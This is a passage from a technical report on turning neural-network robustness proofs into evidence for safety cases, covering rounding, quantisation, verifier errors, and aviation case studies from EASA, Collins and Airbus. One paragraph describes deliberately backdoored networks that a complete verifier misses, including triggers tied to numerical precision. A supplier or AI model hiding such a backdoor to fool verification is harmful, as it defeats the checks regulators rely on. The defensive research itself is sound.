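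Requiring a radius of at least B lets an attacker get inputs rejected by moving them towards a decision boundary. With Lipschitz certificates, a change of size B reduces the radius by at most B, so an attacker limited to B cannot force the rejection of an input whose original radius is at least 2B. For the LipNeXt network with certified accuracy of 55.8% at 108/255 on CIFAR-10, an attacker limited to B = 36/255 can cause neither an error nor a rejection on at least 55.8% of images. The attacker may be able to force rejections on many of the rest, so the system needs a safe response to rejected inputs.

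Certificates can also help attackers by revealing where no adversarial example exists, which narrows the search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. They accept that even a partial guarantee improves security, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent and result in "security theatre". This is mainly a criticism of how people present certificates, and a safety case can reduce the danger by stating B and the reasons for it.

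### Rejecting inputs far from D

A monitor could make the coverage premise true by measuring the distance from each input to the nearest point of D and rejecting the input if the distance exceeds X. *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) analyses classifiers of this form, which accept a union of balls. They can use all the known points as centres without training, but they must compare each new input with every point. For CIFAR-10, that means about 154 million subtractions per image. The cut-off is also abrupt, so with X = 0.031 the monitor accepts an image 0.030 from the nearest point and rejects one 0.032 away.

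At that radius, the monitor would reject almost every genuine new photograph. Loosening the threshold until the monitor rejects only 1% of held-out images would put most accepted images outside the certified balls, where the proofs don't apply. Even at that rate, the monitor would reject 1,080 images an hour from a camera that takes 30 a second.

Another drawback of a strict monitor is that it could make the network unnecessary. If every accepted input is within X of a labelled point and has the same label as that point, the system could just return that label.

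Measuring distance between internal features makes the monitor less strict, but it can miss changes that matter. When Zhang and colleagues compared these distances for original and low-contrast MNIST images, the two distributions were too similar to detect the change reliably, even though robustness differed greatly between the two sets of images.

Another option is to reject inputs on which the model has low confidence. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) describes a model whose confidence is certified to be low throughout large balls around images of random noise. The confidence limit is 1.1 divided by the number of classes, or 11% for CIFAR-10. A monitor that rejected inputs below this limit would have rejected 5.3% of the genuine photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set and no MNIST test images. The certificate also covers only inputs near noise, not images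 of fog or unfamiliar objects.

Monitoring is much easier when the input has few dimensions. For the ACAS Xu properties, which cover whole ranges of flight conditions, a monitor only has to check that each of the five inputs is within its range, and the argument doesn't depend on D.

### Weighting failures by how often they occur

For images, an engineer can instead divide the inputs into regions, estimate the failure rate in each, and weight it by how often the system will meet that region. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, base their method on this idea. They call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile. The probability that the model misclassifies the next input is then

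total failure rate = Σ (frequency of region i × failure rate in region i)

For example, a road-sign classifier might have these three regions:

| Region | Frequency | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Low sun | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00100 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.00118 |

Low sun accounts for 1% of the inputs but 85% of the failures. Eliminating every failure in clear daylight would lower the total by only 8%, while halving the failure rate in low sun would lower it by 42%. The total is also sensitive to how often each condition occurs. If low sun made up 3% of the inputs, with the share of clear daylight reduced to match, the total would be 0.0032.

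A random test set of 10,000 images would include about 100 with low sun. If the model failed on 10 of those, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on low-sun images would run from about 5% to 18%, which puts the total failure rate between 0.0007 and 0.0019. Collecting more low-sun images would narrow this range far more than collecting more daylight ones.

Dong and colleagues use much smaller regions, which they call cells:

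1. Divide the input space into cells smaller than the gap between classes, so that each cell should have a single correct label.
2. Estimate each cell's frequency by fitting a smooth density to the collected data.
3. Estimate each cell's failure rate, for example by running the model on random inputs from the cell.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the results and combine the uncertainties.

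The method assumes that the data come from actual use, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers often balance training data between classes instead. It also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell and that the estimates are independent. If a cell contains conflicting labels, the method uses a cautious failure rate of 1.

The method makes a less cautious assumption about cells that contain no data and so have no known label. It treats the model's most common answer in such a cell as correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell, its estimated failure rate there is zero.

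This may explain a puzzling result in their main example, where each input is a pair of numbers and there are 250 × 250 cells. The estimated failure rate was 0.0049, but the error rate on test data was 0.018. If the test data came from the operational profile, both figures estimate the same quantity and should be close. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the model's robustness, but robustness in an empty cell shows only that the model's answer is stable. Their 97.5% upper bound, 0.0049 to four decimal places, also looks too low, because their formula gives 0.0088 with the variance they list. An engineer who uses the lower estimate should explain why it differs from the test error.

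Images need a different version of the method, because dividing 3,072 pixel values into steps of 0.1 would create 10³⁰⁷² cells. Dong and colleagues compress each CIFAR-10 image to 16 numbers, estimate frequencies in that smaller space, and test the model in balls around a random selection of reconstructed images. The result is a weighted average over balls near known data, which again leaves out the gaps between the balls.

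Proofs can replace random testing within a cell only if they cover nearly all of it. Suppose an MNIST cell extends 0.3 from its centre in each of the 784 pixels, and a verifier proves robustness out to 0.27. The proof covers 0.9⁷⁸⁴ of the cell's volume, or about 10⁻³⁶, so it hardly lowers the worst-case failure rate.

The weighted total is still useful for comparing models, because it combines accuracy and robustness in one number. Dong and colleagues tested this on a ground vehicle that detects traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.98 to 0.81. They concluded that such a large loss of accuracy can make a model less reliable overall, even if it is more robust.

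## Gaps between the verified model and the deployed system

The deployed system is almost never exactly the model that was verified, although the arguments so far assume that it is. Most verifiers analyse a mathematical description of the network in which every number is exact. The deployed system runs compiled code with rounded numbers on a particular chip, and image-processing software alters the inputs before the network receives them. Any of these differences can make a certificate false for the system in use.

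### Rounding errors

Networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020 (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021, *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*).

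If a verifier proves that the margin is at least 0.3 throughout the ball, an error of a millionth in the scores can't change the class. But a complete verifier also accepts a minimum margin of 10⁻⁹, which rounding can easily turn negative. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) altered MNIST test images so that a decision boundary lay almost exactly at the edge of the ball, and MIPVerify, a complete verifier, still declared the network robust. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds, proved robustness for 29 of 32 unaltered images, but its looser bounds kept it from certifying any of the altered ones.

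*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether Lipschitz certificates are always loose enough to absorb rounding errors. The certifier it uses computes with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but the proof assumes the network also runs in exact arithmetic. Murray searched from test images towards a decision boundary and found 30 false certificates for each of three networks, at l2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to as much as 0.009.

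Those 32-bit radii are far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, an attack restricted to 8-bit images found no false certificate for any unaltered test image.

The result changed when Murray altered the weights of an MNIST network to add a million to every unit in its last hidden layer, then subtract the effect in the output layer. The two steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in floating point, rounding loses the small digits that determine the answer. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the attack found an 8-bit image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same change on CIFAR-10 produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

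Rounding is a minor concern at ordinary radii for an honestly trained 32-bit network, but an authority that receives a model from a supplier can't assume it was trained honestly. Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor that MIPVerify missed completely, and they note that whoever submits a model may also control how it runs. Murray describes later work in which the trigger is the computing environment, so the model misbehaves only under a particular order of addition or numerical precision.

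Murray's remedy adds two terms to the Lipschitz check. It certifies x only if

margin(x) > L × X + E₁ + E₂

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other point in the ball. The check needs both because it compares two computed margins, each with its own error. With a margin of 0.50, L × X = 0.45 and rounding bounds of 0.03 each, the ordinary check passes but the new one fails.

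The table gives the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measured internal values to tighten the rounding bounds.

| Network and l2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing), 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
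| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. Its drawbacks are small on MNIST but severe on CIFAR-10, and it certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a serious limitation because specialised chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. Most other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, do not account for rounding in the network. An engineer who uses one can require a margin of at least 0.01, for example, instead of any positive margin, but still needs a reason to believe that rounding errors stay below 0.01.

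### Quantisation

32-bit arithmetic is often too demanding for small devices, so developers quantise the network, storing its weights and intermediate values as 8-bit integers, for example. This usually changes the numbers far more than 32-bit rounding does. For instance, the small network with margin ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1 has a true radius of 0.5 around (1, 0). If quantisation reduces the weight on each hidden unit from 1 to 0.9, the margin near that point becomes 1.8x₁ − 1, which reaches zero at x₁ ≈ 0.56. The radius is now about 0.44, so a proof at X = 0.48 that is correct for the original network is false for the quantised one.

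Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, warn that quantisation can make a verified network vulnerable to attack. Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, tested several image classifiers and found that quantisation errors were rare and hard to predict but very significant. Comparing a network before and after quantisation on a few thousand images could easily miss them.

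The best solution is to verify the quantised network itself. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, which removes one source of uncertainty. But Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that this needs different tools. Existing methods use integer programming or solvers that work on individual bits. Lechner and colleagues developed a complete verifier for quantised networks, which runs entirely on a graphics processor, and a training method that makes these networks easier to certify. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) notes that developers may quantise one trained network to several widths, and each format needs its own proof.

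Another option is to bound the difference between the two networks' scores. If quantisation changes each score by at most 0.05 anywhere in the ball, the margin falls by at most 0.1, so any point with a proven margin above 0.1 remains certified. Murray cites tools that compute such bounds, but they again treat both networks as exact.

### Conversion, compilation and hardware

Before verification, developers usually convert the network to ONNX, a common exchange format. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this step as largely manual and unverified. When they checked in 2024, the ONNX documentation for convolution had no mathematical definition. An ONNX file also does not fix the order of additions, and the software that runs it may merge layers or switch between convolution algorithms that round differently. The verification competition checks every counterexample with one fixed version of this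 software to avoid disputes, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still depend on the details of how the network runs.

A compiler turns the network into fast code for a particular chip, often by reordering its arithmetic. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this changes a prediction. For each input, they ran the original and compiled models on random perturbations drawn from a ball around it. A sequential test accepted the compiled model at that input if it could show, with a stated confidence, that the two models disagreed on at most 0.1% of the ball. Across 840 checks with two widely used compilers, the test accepted 817, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided.

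This is reassuring about ordinary noise, but the compiled model may still disagree with the verified model on 0.1% of the ball, so the proof of robustness does not carry over. An attacker needs only one such point. The test also compares the models with each other, not with the true label.

In principle, an engineer could avoid all these gaps by verifying the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of them and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The largest network had 170,000 parameters, while the VGG-16 network in the verification competition has about 800 times as many. For now, verifying the code is realistic only for very small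 networks or single layers.

Even verified code can fail if the hardware does. Kushner and colleagues point to bit flips, in which radiation or a deliberate attack changes a stored number. They propose computing the most significant digits three times, although their hardware design is unfinished. Error-correcting memory and regular checksums of the stored weights would catch many such faults, but not errors inside the processor. Under European aviation guidance, developers should also show that a model keeps its properties once implemented on the target platform.

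### Image preprocessing

The certificate covers changes to the numbers that enter the network, but noise and attacks change what the camera records. Software between the camera and the network may resize, sharpen or compress the image, and each step changes the size of a perturbation.

Suppose the software shrinks an image by averaging blocks of four pixels. If no camera pixel changes by more than 0.01, no average does either, so an l-infinity certificate at 0.01 still holds for the camera image. If the software instead sharpens the image by multiplying each pixel by 5 and subtracting its four neighbours, a change of 0.01 in the camera image can become 0.09 at the network's input. The same certificate then covers camera changes of only about 0.0011, which is less than one step of an 8-bit file.

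Both operations are weighted sums, so an engineer can add them to the network as extra layers and verify everything together. Compression is harder to handle because it rounds values, and a tiny change can move a value to the next rounding level. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy differed by 6% between platforms once the comparison included camera noise and image processing.

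### Retraining

A certificate applies to one set of weights and provides little evidence about any other. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks with different seeds, and the share of images proved stable varied widely between networks at all three reported radii.

| l-infinity radius | Average over ten seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
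| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The spread is so large partly because the average falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 of radius. Two networks whose typical radii differ by 0.001 can therefore have very different scores at 0.007, which is another reason to report the whole curve. For the ten networks that detected frost on Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points at radii of 0.0003 to 0.0009. Those radii are less than a quarter of one 8-bit step if pixels run from 0 to 1, so the result has little practical meaning for image noise.

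Le and Cao also compared these spreads with the improvements reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, which were at most 9.85 points. Their conclusion that such improvements are likely to be unconvincing goes too far, because they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, while the papers study methods designed for certification, whose results may vary much less. The verifier also had a limit of five minutes per image, so part of the spread may come from how hard each network was to verify. Still, none of the eleven papers reported a confidence interval, and a developer who wants to claim that a training method gives robust networks should test it with several seeds.

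A certificate used in a safety case no longer applies once anyone changes the model's weights, even by fine-tuning on a few new images. Repeating the same training run with the same seed can also give different weights on different hardware, and Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy from this cause. The developer therefore has to repeat the verification for every release, which is feasible if it takes a day or two but much harder if it takes months.

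### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition. Rounding inside a certifier can cause errors too, even if the network runs perfectly. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes adversarial examples that lie inside the certified radius of unaltered test images. Its remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each computed number with a range certain to contain the exact value.

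Checking a proof takes more work than checking a counterexample. Some verifiers can output a proof that a much smaller program can check step by step. For the small network at X = 0.4, both hidden units are active, so an error requires 2x₁ ≤ 1, while every point in the ball has x₁ ≥ 0.6. The verifier records that doubling the second inequality contradicts the first. The checker doubles it to get 2x₁ ≥ 1.2 and confirms that no x₁ satisfies both this and 2x₁ ≤ 1. A branch-and-bound proof needs a record like this for every final case, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

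Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce checkable proofs of its answers, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic and so could itself make rounding errors. Researchers have since written a checker with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about programs, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that the exact arithmetic makes it slower. They list no proof output for α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier, so an engineer may have to choose between it and a verifier whose answers can be checked.

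A more ambitious remedy is to prove the verifier itself correct, as was done for the certifier that Murray tested, but its exact arithmetic is slow. For the CIFAR-10 network, it needed tens of hours to calculate the bounds from which it derives the Lipschitz constant. Murray's version takes 19.5 seconds and gets almost identical bounds, but the machine-checked proof covers only its underlying theory, not the 2,000 lines of Python that carry out the calculation. Doing the whole verification inside a theorem prover, a program that checks every logical step, would remove this weakness, but *Vehicle* (2024) reports that the largest network verified this way had a few hundred neurons.

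These methods protect against bugs, not against false assumptions. Murray's false certificates came from a certifier that was proved correct for exact arithmetic.

### From the classifier to the whole system

A proof about a network is still a proof about one component. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the remaining argument into three steps:

1. Prove a property of the network, such as a limit on its error.
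2. Prove that the network together with its preprocessing and output conversion then has a corresponding property in physical units.
3. Prove that the whole system is safe if that property holds.

The simulated cruise control described earlier follows this pattern. Without the proof that the controller could tolerate the estimation error, the bound on that error would not have ruled out collisions.

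Other tools analyse the network together with the machine it controls. They start with a set of possible positions and speeds, calculate every command the network could give, and use equations of motion to find every state the machine could reach next. Repeating these steps can prove, for example, that a vehicle stays at least 2 metres from an obstacle for the next ten seconds. This works best when the network receives only a few measurements. If it receives camera images, the analysis also needs a model of which images the camera could record in each state, and that model is another assumption to justify.

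A perfectly stable classifier can be part of an unsafe system. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second and its classifier recognises every obstacle within 80 metres, whatever the noise. The car covers 15 metres in the half second the system takes to react, then another 75 metres braking at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 90 metres to stop, so it hits a stationary obstacle first recognised at 80 metres, although the classifier made no mistake.

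An unstable classifier can also be harmless. Suppose a warehouse robot uses one to choose its route, and a separate laser scanner cuts the motor whenever anything comes within a metre. A misread image may send the robot down the wrong aisle, but if it can always stop within 30 centimetres, it won't drive into a stationary person whom the scanner detects. The safety argument depends on the scanner and the brakes, so a certificate for the classifier would add almost nothing to it.

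## Robustness results as evidence in a safety case

The value of a certificate in a safety case depends on the argument that connects it to the claim that the system is safe.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using a standard called Goal Structuring Notation. They put the main claim at the top and split it into smaller claims, explaining the reasoning behind each split, until each claim is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support directly. The tree also records the context and assumptions that the argument depends on.

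Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a car that reads road signs. The main claim of its safety case might be that missing a stop sign never causes the car to enter a junction at speed. Three smaller claims could support this: the detector finds every stop sign in time, the classifier doesn't mistake a stop sign for another sign, and the car brakes once it has the right label. Proofs of robustness could be evidence for the claim about the classifier, but not for the other two.

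Paterson and colleagues, who work at the University of York, created AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role, its environment and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
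3. Show that the data for training and testing are suitable for those requirements.
4. Show that the training process is suitable too.
5. Verify that the trained model meets the requirements on inputs it was not trained on.
6. Show that the component still meets the system's safety requirements once it is installed.

Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a template for part of the tree with blanks for the details of a particular system. Patterns save effort, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

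A robustness result is evidence for stage 5, but it depends on the required radius from stage 2 and the dataset from stage 3. A mistake in either weakens the safety case even if every proof is correct. If verification reveals conditions in which the model fails, engineers may have to return to those stages to revise the robustness requirements or collect more data.

### The argument in six premises

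To get from "robust within distance X of dataset D" to a claim about a deployed system, a safety case needs six premises.

| Premise | Evidence for it | What would defeat it | Does the robustness result bear on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong outputs under small input changes can cause a named hazard | Hazard analysis of the whole system | The wrong output cannot lead to harm | Hardly, though counterexamples show which wrong outputs are possible |
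| 2. The distance measure and X cover those changes | Sensor measurements; a justified limit on what attackers can do | A realistic change outside the ball | No, because the verifier takes X as given |
| 3. The model is robust within X of the points in D | Proofs or, more weakly, failed attacks | A counterexample, a wrong label in D or a bug in the verifier | Yes, this is the result |
| 4. D represents the inputs in use | Random sampling from actual use | New conditions, such as night or another camera | No, the proofs are just as valid for an unrepresentative D |
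| 5. The deployed system is the one verified | Proofs about the quantised network; tests on the target hardware | Retraining, rounding or different preprocessing | Slightly, because a large proven margin leaves room for rounding |
| 6. Safeguards catch the remaining failures, or the failures are tolerable | Tests of the safeguards; analysis of the consequences | A safeguard that fails in the same conditions as the model | Partly, because it limits how many failures remain |

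If all six premises hold, small input changes will not cause the named hazard more often than the safety case allows. Other hazards need their own arguments. If premise 1 is false, as it is for the warehouse robot with a laser scanner, the proofs are still correct but irrelevant to the safety case.

The result establishes only premise 3. If an engineer is 95% sure of each of the other five premises, the probability that all five hold could be as low as 75%. More verification would hardly change that figure, but better sensor measurements or a second safeguard could raise it.

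Some systems don't need to rely on D as a sample. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) suggests that a simple system could round each input to one in its training data. If three sensors have 100 levels each, and the data include every combination, the network can receive only a million inputs, and engineers can test them all. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière, his colleague at the aircraft equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace, presents a way to bound the error on unseen inputs with a proof instead of statistics.

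For premise 6, Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a backup planner each propose a way around another aircraft. A separate monitor predicts where each plan would lead and chooses between them. The developers also tested this setup with a deliberately defective network. If the monitor and the backup are reliable enough, the safety case needs little evidence about the network, so engineers may do better to focus their verification on the monitor.

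### ForMuLA and the remaining life of a bearing

The ForMuLA project (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance) shows how much of this argument a real aviation case can supply. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published its report in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project verified a deep network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground.

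*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that estimates a number from sensor readings taken at several successive moments. Because the output is a number, stability means that the estimate changes by no more than a set amount. The paper expresses this and other requirements as linear constraints that an existing verification tool could check. It combines abstract interpretation, which bounds the output over a whole region of inputs, with falsification, which runs the network to search for a counterexample.

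Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, released the problem so that others could test their verifiers on it, and it is still part of the annual verification competition. Ladner and colleagues list three networks of different sizes and three types of property:

| Property | Inputs covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 to 16 input values change, by 5% to 40% | The estimate stays close to the original |
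| Monotonicity | Readings shift steadily in one direction, by 5% to 20% | The estimate moves in the expected direction |
| If-then | All inputs within stated ranges | The estimate stays within an expected range |

The if-then properties don't depend on D, because they cover whole ranges of inputs. Checking them can also reveal that a network is stable but wrong, such as one that predicts 500 hours even for badly worn bearings.

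A regulator used to aviation engineers' vocabulary could think that a local robustness result covers extreme conditions. Cofer, who worked on the verification with Kirov, uses "stability" for behaviour under small changes around data points and "robustness" for behaviour near the edge of the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help check stability, robustness and intended behaviour against some of its objectives for machine learning. When it announced the report, it described these methods as an efficient means of compliance. But it found that the tools needed further development, especially for models with many inputs. Some of that development has happened since, as the results of the 2026 competition show.

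Suppose a safety case used the ForMuLA checks to argue that small sensor errors won't lead to a bearing failing in service. Overestimating the bearing's remaining life is the hazard, because it could leave a worn bearing in place too long, whereas an underestimate only wastes money. A requirement that limits changes in the estimate in both directions is therefore stricter than necessary for safety. If the estimate is 500 hours, the requirement might allow sensor errors to lower it by any amount but not to raise it above 550.

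The perturbations also have to match real sensor faults. If ten sensors each report at 20 moments, the network receives 200 numbers. A miscalibrated sensor would shift all 20 of its readings. A check that varies only 16 numbers would miss this fault, even if it varied them by 40%.

In guidance from York's SAFESCAD project on cars that share control with a driver, Grese and Pasareanu describe a sensitivity check that would help here. It finds the smallest change to a single input that changes the network's prediction. For the bearing, an engineer would look for the smallest change that moves the estimate out of its permitted range. If that takes a 3% change in vibration but a 30% change in temperature, the vibration sensor is the one that needs to be accurate or have a backup. An asymmetric version measures increases and decreases separately, which would show whether a sensor that reads low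 is more dangerous than one that reads high.

The weakest premise is that the dataset D represents the inputs the model will receive in use. Kirov and colleagues wanted the model to be stable across all inputs, but to make verification efficient they replaced this global property with local ones around the points of the test dataset. They left for future work an empirical check of this replacement and a mathematical bound on the error it introduces.

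Failures are easier to tolerate on the ground because crews can inspect a bearing before an aircraft flies. Ladner and colleagues mention that such estimates could also inform pilots during flight. For that use, the network and its proofs could stay the same, but the safety case would need a new hazard analysis and new safeguards.

### Airbus and the stress on aircraft parts

Airbus has published fuller results for a similar problem. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) studied prototype networks that predict the stress in parts of an aircraft structure from the loads on it. The networks replace a slow physical simulation, so that maintenance can follow each aircraft's history instead of a worst-case schedule for the whole fleet. Each network has 216 inputs, 81 outputs and about 77,000 parameters.

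The stability requirement, based on advice from aircraft structure experts, lets every input vary by up to 5% of its value. An output of at most 10 may then change by up to 1, and a larger output by up to 5%. A test point passes only if all 81 outputs stay within their limits.

Ducoffe and colleagues checked 1,000 test points that represented the operating conditions. They first ran an attack, then computed linear bounds, then ran a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. The table shows the results for two of the five networks.

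| Passes through the training data | Broken by the attack | Proved by linear bounds | Proved by the complete verifier | Total time | Time with the complete verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 442 | 554 | 4 | 16.6 seconds | 267 seconds |
| 500 | 448 | 529 | 23 | 320 seconds | 1,091 seconds |

No points were left unresolved, so the first network's share of stable points on this dataset was exactly 55.8%. Allowing only for sampling error, the share in use would be between about 53% and 59%. Longer training did not help. A safety case could not claim that either network is stable under 5% load errors, because the attack found violations at more than two-fifths of the points.

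The attack found every violation, so the proofs revealed no new failures. But only the proofs could show that the other 558 points had none. Before using formal methods, Airbus engineers sampled random inputs around each test point, which could not have shown this.

Most violations involved outputs above 10, and the requirement itself may be part of the reason. It allows an output of 10 to change by 1 but an output of 11 to change by only 0.55, and the allowance returns to 1 only when the output reaches 20. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating looser limits.

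As with the simulated cruise control, a safety case would also have to add the network's ordinary error, because the stability check compares the network's outputs with each other, not with those of the physical simulation.

Unlike ForMuLA, Airbus varied all the inputs at once, but it varied them by a smaller percentage and checked only stability. Neither study attempts the full six-premise argument. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), from Thales and the Swedish university KTH, did similar work on networks that detect faults in satellites. They used the verifier Marabou to measure how far an input can change before the output becomes unstable. Crews can't inspect a satellite in orbit, so its safety case would rely more heavily on the network.

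The Airbus results were most useful for finding out what to fix. In the follow-up *Robustness Verification*, Ducoffe (2024) reports that about 40% of the outputs caused problems, while the rest were naturally robust. Certified training of separate networks for five of the weak outputs reduced the attack's success rate by 5% to 10%, which left much of the problem unsolved.

### How much of the risk a proof removes

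A common objection to this kind of evidence is that most accidents happen in conditions nobody foresaw, which are outside every ball around known data. Paterson and colleagues accept that no dataset could include every condition a camera might encounter on open roads. Suppose a fleet of cars makes 100 dangerous errors a year, 90 in situations missing from D and 2 caused by small changes to inputs in D. Perfect robustness around D would prevent at most those 2 errors.

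*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, likewise treats robustness as one of seven main challenges. The others include data quality and the resilience of the whole system when a component fails.

The argument in favour of proofs is that they rule out a specific type of failure that tests can't. Cofer points out that reaching 100% on the coverage measures in conventional software standards is too easy with a neural network and does not detect unintended behaviour.

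Verification can also uncover failures that nobody foresaw. Cofer and two colleagues used Marabou to analyse a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The network always turned the aircraft away from another flying dangerously close in the same direction, but it did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The engineers had to think of the rule that the aircraft should turn away, but not of the encounter that broke it. However, this check covered ranges of flight conditions, so it is better evidence for verification in general than for robustness around a dataset.

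Which side is right depends mostly on the inputs. Cofer thinks small networks that take a few sensor readings with known limits can reach high levels of assurance. A verifier can cover the full range of such readings, which makes unforeseen inputs much less likely. He considers vision networks the hardest to verify, because they are large and their requirements are hard to state.

For a camera on open roads, the objection seems correct about accidents. The proofs are more valuable when there is an attacker, who can search for rare errors and then cause them repeatedly.

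### What 62% certified can support

Few networks are robust at every point of D, so most safety cases would have to rely on a partial result. In the earlier example with 1,000 points, the model was provably robust at 620 and failed at 250, and the other 130 were unresolved. So it is not robust around all of D, but the 62% result can support narrower claims.

One use is in a risk calculation. If D is a random sample of the inputs in use, about 38% of new inputs have no guarantee, and a cautious engineer assumes that the model gets all of them wrong. If a safeguard misses one error in 1,000, the combined failure rate is

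0.38 × 0.001 = 0.00038 per input

Without a robustness result, the same cautious assumption would give 0.001. A certified accuracy of 62% lowers the figure by a factor of only 2.6, while 99% would lower it by a factor of 100. The safeguard lowers it far more than the proofs do, but only if its errors are independent of the model's. A second camera blinded by the same low sun might miss half of the model's errors instead of one in 1,000.

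A safety case can also limit the claim to the most dangerous errors. A road-sign classifier with 62% certified accuracy overall might have 97% on stop signs. Or a verifier might prove that almost no stop sign can be misread as a speed limit, even though some could be misread as a give-way sign. Engineers should use the hazard analysis to choose these claims before they see the results. With 43 types of sign, a few will probably score high by chance, and a claim chosen afterwards could rest on one of those.

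Grese and Pasareanu suggest using verified regions as guards while the system runs. The system acts on the network's answer only if the input lies inside a verified region, and otherwise does something safer. A safety controller could also use the regions to look up how much confidence to place in each answer. Both uses suit networks with few input variables. Photographs have many, and a new one almost never falls inside a certified region.

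Whether a guard is practical depends on what happens to inputs outside the verified regions. If the verified regions contain 62% of a bearing's readings, the maintenance crew can use the normal inspection schedule for the other 38%, and the only downside is some unnecessary inspections. But a car would be useless if it had to stop for 38% of its camera images.

The 250 failures also need attention, because each is a known case in which the model gives a wrong answer. Some may be harmless, and Ducoffe and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether the outputs that fail most often are relevant. That is reasonable if, say, the part in question carries little load. But dropping a requirement only because the model failed it gives a regulator no reason to think the system is safe, so the safety case should record the original requirement, the failures and the engineering reason for the change.

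## What regulators and standards now ask for

None of the main regulations and standards for learned systems sets a value for X. Most leave developers to choose and justify suitable levels, and they differ in how much of the method they prescribe. Aviation has the most detailed guidance, because the European regulator EASA has been publishing it since 2021.

### Stability and robustness in EASA's concept paper

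EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its AI concept paper, came out in March 2024. It lists objectives that an applicant for approval should meet, each with a code such as LM-12. Most come with an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's current idea of how to meet the objective. The paper is guidance, not law, but EASA can refer to it in individual approval projects. It covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight, and excludes models that keep learning in use.

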